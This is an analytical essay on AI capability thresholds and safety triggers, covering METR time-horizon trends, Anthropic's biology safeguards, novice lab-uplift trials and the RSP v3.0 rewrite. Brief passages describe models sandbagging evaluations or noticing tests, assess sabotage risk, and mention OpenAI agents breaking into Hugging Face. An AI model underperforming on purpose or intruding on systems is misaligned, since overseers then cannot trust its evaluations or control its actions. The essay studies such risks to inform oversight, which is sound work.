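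The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. The 5.7 would therefore stay between about 4.8 and 6.9. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to more than four months of progress. This error doesn't matter if the developer sets both the trigger and the danger level on METR's own scale, because both shift together, but it does matter if the developer defines the danger in real working hours.

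Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models would have crossed a buffer in the 2-to-30-minute range much faster than its size suggested. Above half an hour, difficulty rises more steadily with task length, which makes the formula more reasonable for today's models.

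### What task length leaves out

METR's doubling time comes largely from software tasks whose answers a computer can check. Companies train models intensively on this kind of work because automatic checking gives a clear signal of success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two of METR's tests of judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and scored philosophical arguments worse than people did.

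The 5.7 may therefore be too large for a danger that depends on judgment, such as choosing good research directions. For biological weapons it could be too large or too small, because the danger depends partly on what a novice can do at a laboratory bench, and a software measure is weak evidence of that.

Because the horizon is measured at a 50 percent success rate, danger could also arrive well before it reaches the feared length. An attacker who can retry easily may do serious damage with a model that succeeds once in twenty attempts. A scheme that fails after a single mistake would need much greater reliability, so it would become possible later. METR's figures are also for public models, so a company with a stronger unreleased model has less time than it would estimate from them.

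### The price of an early trigger

Moving the trigger earlier sets it off for more harmless models. Suppose 10 percent of models are dangerous, and a test catches 95 percent of those but also flags 20 percent of the harmless ones. Among 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 180 | 275 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 720 | 725 |

Only 95 of the 275 alarms, about 35 percent, are correct, even though the test catches nearly every dangerous model. Harmless models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one, so even a modest error rate produces many false alarms. If only 1 percent of models were dangerous, fewer than 5 percent of alarms would be correct. The test is much better at ruling danger out, since an unflagged model has only a 0.7 percent chance of being dangerous.

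Now suppose the developer moves the trigger earlier, so that the test catches 99 percent of dangerous models but flags half of the harmless ones. This change prevents four more late triggers and causes 270 more false alarms, or about 68 for each late trigger prevented. Under the cost rule, the pessimist who thinks a late trigger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should accept that trade, but the optimist who thinks it is nine times as bad should not.

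A second, harder test can remove many of the false alarms. If it catches 90 percent of the dangerous models among the 275 and flags 5 percent of the harmless ones, about 95 alarms remain and 90 percent of them are right. But the two tests together miss about 14 dangerous models, up from 5 with the first test alone. The calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated, which would not hold if a model failed both because nobody gave it the right tools.

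These proportions are invented. A company tests a few closely related models, not 1,000 separate ones, so one flaw in a test could cause false alarms for several models in a row.

### How the warning wears away

Tests stop giving useful measurements once models solve most of the tasks. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest software horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks, up from about 5 hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. But Opus 4.6 had solved nearly all the tasks in the test, and METR's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that range covers about 13 months of progress, which is longer than the nine-month buffer.

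METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original forecast, but the tasks have changed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. A test that no longer measures well can make a warning seem more or less urgent than it is.

Weak elicitation also shrinks the buffer. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, further training and tools, and testers who do it badly will underestimate that ability. If attackers find a way to double the length of task a model can complete, the developer loses 3.6 months of notice. Anthropic's first policy specified 1 percent of compute for elicitation. The company later replaced this with a requirement to match the effort it expected from adversaries, which is a better target but harder to check.

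A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The limitations it lists for that argument include the possibilities that such abilities are stronger, and that models notice tests more often, than the company believes.

Sandbagging most undermines tests meant to rule out danger, because a model's failure is reassuring only if the model tried to succeed. In the example above, suppose sandbagging cut the share of dangerous models that the test catches from 95 percent to 60 percent. The share of alarms that are correct would fall from 35 to 25 percent, but the chance that an unflagged model was dangerous would rise from 0.7 to about 5 percent. The pessimist, who acts when the chance of danger reaches 1 percent, would then have to act even after a clean result.

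Finally, ability does not grow smoothly. If one release improves on the last by more than the buffer, no released model falls within it. OpenAI's models went in a single step from never succeeding on AISI's Zero Energy network to succeeding every time, so results from that network alone would have given no warning. If the rise from 5 to 12 hours is taken at face value, growth at that rate would use up a 5.7-fold buffer in about five months instead of nine. Testing during training can restore some warning, because it splits a large jump into smaller ones.

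### Leading and lagging indicators

Companies face the same trade-off when they decide which kind of evidence should fire a trigger. A leading indicator changes before the danger arrives, while a lagging indicator measures effects that have already happened. In OpenAI's framework, either kind is enough to reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, the danger that AI will speed up its own development beyond human control. The leading indicator is an AI research scientist better than any human one. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

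Critics say both indicators come too late. An AI that outperforms the best human researchers is close to the danger itself, so the leading indicator gives little notice. If "several months" means six, the lagging indicator would fire after 30 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. OpenAI's framework also doesn't define a generation precisely, so people could disagree about whether the lagging indicator had fired.

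One proposed replacement is to halt when METR's time horizon reaches two months of work, roughly what a good researcher needs for a conference paper. An independent body would measure it. At the current pace, public models would reach that point around the end of 2027. This trigger would be easier to check, but it would have the same problems as METR's measure, including its weakness on judgment.

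OpenAI can reasonably defend asking for strong evidence at Critical, because it would have to halt development at that level and a false alarm would be very expensive. The framework also has a lower threshold, High, for a model that helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, and High can serve as the early warning. But this works only if the time between High and Critical is long enough to prepare, and AI that speeds up research would shorten that time.

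The choice of lagging indicator also matters a great deal. Anthropic's current threshold for automated research requires the pace of AI progress to double, with some of that doubling plausibly coming from AI, while OpenAI's requires a fivefold increase. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) offers a simple model of how much AI must help researchers to produce such speed-ups. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, and better algorithms come from researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two inputs in each pair contribute equally and AI speeds up only the labour, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve three times as fast, which requires researchers to work nine times as fast. By the same arithmetic, a fivefold speed-up requires researchers to work 81 times as fast. The model is crude, but work inside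 a company could clearly change a lot long before OpenAI's lagging indicator fired.

According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR examined Anthropic's research with access to private data and estimated that progress was running at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Even the top of that range is well short of fivefold.

A forecast can also trigger Anthropic's threshold, which covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". The safety document for its newest model, dated a day earlier, had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the first concerns the direction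 of the company's research and the second concerns a single model.

Forecasts are hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The episode also offers a rough test of how much notice a precursor can give. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, could do about half of five-hour software tasks, within the two-to-eight-hour range of Anthropic's old checkpoint. Anthropic declared its research threshold met about a year later, which was enough time to build safeguards that take nine months. But METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that models from 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning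 threshold, and that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Counting to that date, the notice was less than eight months.

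## What happened when the biological-weapons trigger fired on uncertain evidence?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a set of safeguards it had never used before, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its biological-weapons threshold, though nobody could show that the model was dangerous. This trigger fired about eighteen months before the company's research threshold did.

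The threshold was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training, such as an undergraduate degree, obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measured that help against what people could do with the tools available in 2023. Its own tests focused on biology, where the worst outcome is a pandemic.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had largely decided to use stronger safeguards before Opus 4 was ready. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold to need only ordinary safeguards, but it had improved on stand-in tasks for weapons work. After Sonnet 3.7 launched, Anthropic decided to put the stronger safeguards on its next top model even if the company had not shown by then that they were necessary.

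### What Anthropic tested

In one test, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only ordinary internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent, 2.53 times as high. People using Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model launched alongside Opus 4, averaged 42 percent. All the participants made critical mistakes.

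Anthropic's analysis had treated an improvement of up to 2.8 times as acceptable risk and 5 times or more as significant added risk. Opus 4's improvement was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule the threshold out. The uncertainty from the small groups supports that judgment. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points on each average, so the improvement could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 6.3 times if the two averages were at opposite ends of their margins.

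Once the internet group had scored 25 percent, the exercise also could not show that the model was dangerous. The only possible results were "safe" and "unclear". Five times 25 percent is 125 percent, and no plan can score above 100. Anthropic's alternative standard, a raw gain of 0.8, could not be met either, because the largest possible gain from 25 percent was 0.75.

In another test, the models worked through long virology tasks on their own. Anthropic counted a score below 50 percent as ruling the threshold out, a score above 80 percent as ruling it in, and anything between as unclear. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one task and 72 percent on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 64 percent, both in the unclear band, yet Anthropic released it under ordinary safeguards. Deloitte's experts had found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Anthropic therefore based its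 "cannot rule out" judgment on all the results together, and a stricter reading of the same bands would have put Sonnet 4 under ASL-3 as well.

The remaining evidence was mixed. A multiple-choice virology test was no longer informative, because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts' average of 22.1 percent. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models for three days and thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. They also saw both models make critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Anthropic acknowledged it did not know how test results translated into real attacks. Some of the experts it consulted thought people exaggerate how much hands-on skill matters as a barrier, while others considered it important.

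Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, and said it might remove them if later tests showed they were unnecessary. It had ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next level up, which concerned help to state weapons programmes. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company calling the release "a precautionary and provisional action".

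The filters were meant to stop long chains of help with biological weapons, not single facts that anyone could look up. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' traffic until April 2026, eleven months after the trigger fired. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026.

### OpenAI's decisions that summer

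On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code on a user's behalf. The company treated it as High in biology, the level for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, even though, according to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already on the cusp of High and that the new one was only slightly better. But a developer that compares each model only with the last may never notice that a model has crossed the threshold, even though five successive 15 percent improvements double a model's ability.

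The test results were as ambiguous as Anthropic's. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, the model beat 80 percent of experts with doctorates but did not beat the answers those experts reached together. It was worse than the typical expert at fixing flawed protocols. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The model answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

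Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that would not refuse their requests. They thought it could cut days of research to minutes for graduate students and for scientists from other fields. They found errors that could set someone with moderate experience back months and thousands of dollars. In August OpenAI applied the High safeguards to the reasoning version of GPT-5 for the same precautionary reason.

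### What experts thought the tests implied

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them how likely humans were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how their answers would change if AI models reached various levels of ability.

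The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if a model matched the best team of human experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most of the experts expected models to reach the abilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had matched a leading team on the virology test by April 2025. Models had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

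Taken literally, these answers mean that the risk had quintupled before the survey came out. The extra 1.2 percentage points would amount to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. But an expert who learns that a model passed a test five years early could conclude either that the risk is higher than they thought or that the test was a poorer sign of danger than it seemed. The experts were also imagining a world in which AI had advanced quickly in general, so the increase from 0.3 to 1.5 percent doesn't isolate the effect of one ability.

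The institute also asked experts how safeguards would change the risk. The median expert put it at 1.25 percent if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, and at 0.4 percent if two safeguards were also in place. AI companies would keep the weights of leading models private and defend the models against jailbreaks, and major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

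Those measures would remove about 90% of the added risk, but they go well beyond ASL-3. Anthropic can filter its own models, but it cannot screen DNA orders or stop other developers from publishing their weights. The estimate is therefore a better guide to what governments and the whole industry could achieve than to the benefit of one company's trigger.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners at the laboratory bench. From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind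 and OpenAI, including the Opus 4 series, with the safety filters off.

The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. Before the trial began, the team registered its main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks.

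| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | p = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | p = 0.025 |
| A typical task, from pooled data | | | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks. The interval for the models' effect ranges from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase.

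The secondary results favour the models slightly. The AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them got through 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The estimate in the last row, which pools all the tasks, gives an 85.5 percent probability that the models helped. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered.

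The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between weeks two and eight, people using the models came to find them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

The trial was too small for the success rates the team observed. They had planned for rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the observed rates, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

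Real attackers would face harder conditions in some ways, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified the DNA task. But attackers could spend more than eight weeks on the work and might use the models more skilfully. Participants had only four hours of training with AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

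### How well forecasters predicted the result

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
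| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their predictions were the furthest from the result, perhaps because experts forget how hard the basics are for a beginner. The groups were small, though, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

Experts in the first survey expected models to take years longer than they did to match virologists on a written test, while forecasters in the second expected models to help novices in the laboratory much more than they did. Judged by the laboratory result, a trigger tied to written tests would have fired too soon, at least for the models of mid-2025.

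Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results and one another's predictions. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent.

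The forecasts also moved much closer together, an encouraging sign that evidence can help optimists and pessimists agree. But some of the convergence may have come from people deferring to the group, because Parry and colleagues gave them the results and the other forecasts at the same time.

The forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of people succeeded with AI and only 5 percent without it. They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7 percent in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat.

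### The zone of ambiguity

Six days after Hong and colleagues published, Anthropic described its position as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous.

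One reason was that recruiting people, growing cells and checking samples will always take months, however fast the models improve. Hong and colleagues began their trial one month after Opus 4's release and published the results nine months after the release. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while participants were still doing the lab work, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 by the time the results appeared.

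Because of this delay, trials can rarely justify removing safeguards from today's models, though they can justify keeping them. If a trial shows that an old model is dangerous, a newer and more capable one almost certainly is too, but the newer one may be dangerous even if the old one was harmless.

The ambiguity also made it harder for Anthropic to persuade other companies and governments to act. It had expected that crossing a threshold would give it the evidence to do so, but it could say only that it was unsure. That was enough for it to put safeguards on its own models, but the company called it a weak case for action across the industry.

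A developer can shorten the grey zone in two ways. It can start a trial on an unreleased model, which gives an earlier answer but delays the product. Or it can repeat the same trial on each new generation of models, so that the results show a trend even though each one arrives late. The forecasts for repeats in 2026 and 2030 would then become useful, because they show in advance what a slow trend would look like.

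### Biology thresholds in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1, which is similar to the 2025 threshold, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2, the higher threshold, if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

| Date | Model | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
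| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic "treats" the model as having reached it | Not reached, but a "much less clear judgment" than before |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic judges that the model has reached it | Not reached, with "some uncertainty" |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | The public version keeps strong biology safeguards | Not reached |

Anthropic's wording on CB-1 became firmer between June and September. In June it said only that it would treat Mythos 5 as having reached the threshold. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate knowledge could use that model to develop biological weapons. By September Anthropic said it judged that Mythos 5.1 could enable them to do so. The firmer wording would be more persuasive if a new laboratory trial supported it. Anthropic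 had called the written tests inconclusive in February, so passing them again cannot settle the question.

The grey zone had meanwhile moved up to CB-2. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but not enough to cross that threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that such judgments rest mainly on exercises with people, in which the models failed to show expert-level ideas, sound strategy or an accurate sense of their own limits. These exercises are slow, and Anthropic had apparently introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

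The exercises for Mythos 5.2 show why the judgment is difficult. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of two stand-in projects, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals, with 16 participants each. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it; the same estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

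The model was therefore saving people a lot of time on plans that would probably not have worked. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2. But he wanted Anthropic to say what score would have changed its conclusion, and he doubted that this method would catch a sudden improvement in advance. Without a published number, outsiders cannot tell whether the next safeguards would be triggered by a score of 4 out of 10 or only by an 8.

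In practice, the thresholds no longer make much difference to the public models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that the public version has strong biology safeguards and that biomedical researchers can apply for the less restricted one. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a LessWrong post, points out that Anthropic added protections in response to a threshold its model had met and also to one it had not.

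### Was it a false alarm?

The laboratory trial comes closest to testing whether Opus 4 would have been harmless without ASL-3, because participants used models from that series, among others, with the filters off.

They did no better at the registered outcome than people with a search engine. Even the top of the trial's range, 2.62 times, is below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had considered acceptable. Everyone in the planning exercise had also made critical mistakes, and forecasters who saw the trial's results lowered their estimates of the danger more often than they raised them. These findings are good evidence for the view that the trigger fired too early.

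But the trial covered only part of the work. An attacker also has to obtain materials and release the weapon, and increases in the chance of success at each stage multiply. If a model made success 1.42 times as likely at each of three stages, the whole attempt would be 2.9 times as likely to succeed, above Anthropic's lower threshold. OpenAI's experts also expected the biggest gains among people who already had some laboratory experience, but Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of it.

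According to WDBO, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that unnamed actors had tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes the same report in stronger terms. These attempts make it harder to argue that nobody would misuse an unprotected model, but they do not show how much closer Opus 4 would have brought anyone to making a weapon.

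The cost rule gives a rough idea of how far the trial should change people's minds. The earlier pessimist starts with a 5 percent chance of danger and acts above 1 percent, while the optimist starts at 0.5 percent and acts above 10 percent. Suppose a harmless model would give a null result 95 percent of the time.

| A dangerous model would | Chance that the trial misses it | Pessimist's estimate afterwards | Optimist's estimate afterwards |
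|---|---|---|---|
| Double the odds of success | 64% | 3.4% | 0.34% |
| Triple the odds of success | 27% | 1.5% | 0.14% |

These figures use only Hong and colleagues' finding of no significant difference. Since the AI group did slightly worse, the pessimist's estimates should be lower still, at roughly 2 percent for a doubling and just under 1 percent for a tripling. The pessimist would keep the safeguards if a doubling is dangerous, and would be almost undecided if it takes a tripling. The optimist would never have activated them. Although this was the largest trial of its kind, it changed neither person's position much.

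The decision may also have been reasonable even if the model was harmless. In May 2025 Anthropic had no laboratory results, but one test score was above its own danger line, and experts had reported that the model was different from any they had tested. The filters were also fairly cheap to run. If Anthropic was right in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 had the feared ability, the safeguards were in place at most about fifteen months before a model needed them, a little longer than the nine months of preparation in the earlier examples.

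The evidence so far suggests that Opus 4 would probably not have given most novices the help that the threshold describes, so the trigger was probably early for that model. This remains uncertain because nobody has tested Opus 4 over the whole route to a weapon, or with people who had real laboratory experience, and a developer now has little reason to pay for such a trial of a model from 2025. It would be more useful to know whether Mythos 5.2 would help novices with laboratory work, but Hong and colleagues' results can't show this because they come from models more than a year older.

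## Does the cost of a trigger discourage companies from declaring it crossed?

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI switched on stronger biology safeguards without proof that their models needed them. Those safeguards were fairly cheap, and each company could keep selling its model while using them. Higher thresholds can require security that takes years to build, or a halt. Each company interprets its own test results and pays for the measures they trigger, so it has a reason to conclude that its model is still below the threshold.

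The cost rule shows how strong that reason can be. On the pessimist's figures, a late trigger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose a company would bear a tenth of the harm, and crossing a threshold obliges it to pause development, which costs 20 instead of 1.

| What the trigger requires | Cost | Society should act above | The company prefers to act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 1 | 1% | 9% |
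| A pause | 20 | 17% | 67% |

Society should also want more evidence before a pause than before a filter. But the company starts to require evidence that ambiguous tests will rarely provide, even though the wording of its policy has not changed.

The cost of a trigger can discourage a company from declaring it crossed without anyone lying. A committee that puts the chance of danger between 40 and 80 percent can honestly settle on either end of that range. If the threshold for stopping development is 67 percent, that choice decides whether it stops, and everyone on the committee knows that stopping would cost the company more.

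The temptation to deny crossing a trigger should be weaker when outsiders can check. OpenAI declared in September 2026 that Astra had reached its highest level of hacking ability, and it accepted paused experiments and a delayed training run. Its agents had already broken into Hugging Face by then, so a denial would have been hard to sustain. Outsiders are much less able to check a company's estimate of how much AI is speeding up its own research.

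### Pressure inside Anthropic

The best first-hand account comes from Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its safety policy. He wrote in February 2026 that declaring a model past either of two higher thresholds, one for helping state weapons programmes and the other for dramatically accelerating AI research, could have badly damaged the company. The policy would then have called for a pause or slowdown that rivals did not share, which he thought would bring little public benefit. He had felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked these abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he wished the pressure weren't there.

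An employee's admission about his own employer is better evidence than an outsider's suspicion. But Karnofsky also led the rewrite that removed those requirements, and his claim that the old policy had a distorting effect helps justify the rewrite. Someone under pressure may also misjudge whether that pressure affected his colleagues' decisions.

The thresholds were burdensome mainly because people understood them to require protecting the model's weights from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that level of security in time without stopping development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's work enough to have a similar effect.

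The ASL-3 filters were more manageable. Karnofsky credits the policy with getting many busy teams to work together on them, and he doubts they would have done so otherwise. A trigger seems to motivate a company when the safeguard is hard but achievable. If the safeguard is out of reach, the company's only practical response may be to argue that the model has not crossed the threshold.

A company can also make a trigger less burdensome by changing what the safeguard has to do. Anthropic amended its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Some staff had believed the standard was meant to stop even technical employees with authorised access to the weights, a goal Karnofsky considered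 unrealistic in the time available. The narrower standard may well have been sensible, but anyone watching only the capability threshold would have missed the change.

On 10 February 2026 the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which covered much of what it would have had to cover if the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later the company dropped that threshold in a new version of the policy.

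### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. Most readers took this to mean the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, a rewrite of the policy, took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance group GovAI, describes the main changes.

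| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | An implied promise to pause | No such promise |
| Safeguards at higher thresholds | Anthropic's own obligations, mostly undefined | Recommendations for the whole industry, with a more modest plan for Anthropic |
| Protecting weights from states | Expected at the next safety level | An industry recommendation only |
| Reporting on risk | Mostly tied to individual models and standards | A Risk Report every three to six months |
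| Plans for later safeguards | Further safety levels, largely undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that do not bind the company |

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they were better and cost about as much.

The Risk Reports cover public models and any internal model that adds significant risk. They estimate the total risk and the part that Anthropic's own models add, and they explain why the company decided to go ahead. If that decision rests partly on the added risk being small, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. The Trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company.

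Anthropic sets the goals on its safety roadmap and judges whether it has met them. One goal was to build an internal method that could find more ways around its weapons filters than the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company compared the two, judged the goal complete on 6 October, nearly three months early, and removed it from the list. That judgement may have been right, but it relied on the company's own comparison.

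Anthropic made four smaller revisions by July. In April it stated that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. Later that month it let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

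### A broken promise or a more honest policy?

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise just as keeping it was about to become expensive. The company had always reserved the right to revise its policy, but it had let people believe that its commitment to pause was binding, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He now says he would have pushed for a much less ambitious first version if he had known how hard people would find it to accept changes.

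Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously enough to lose money over it. Calling the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report while justifying the release would not have the same effect. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and they may copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

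Anthropic's main defence is that a pause by one company would not reduce the danger. In June 2026 it argued that such a pause would mostly give the lead to developers that kept going (The Next Web, *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). It says it would support a pause if several well-resourced developers in several countries "agree to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). Karnofsky adds that a company that paused while its evidence was still ambiguous would look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

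This argument is hard to test, and any developer can use it, including one that wanted to continue anyway. Williams and Freund think the collective problem is real, but they also point out that Anthropic is therefore obliged to campaign harder for regulation than it had.

The second defence, which is easier to check, is that staff can describe a model's danger more accurately if conceding it no longer forces the company to stop. Williams and Freund find this fairly persuasive. They think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use an exception to escape it, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, because the exception would have rewarded the company for arguing that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.

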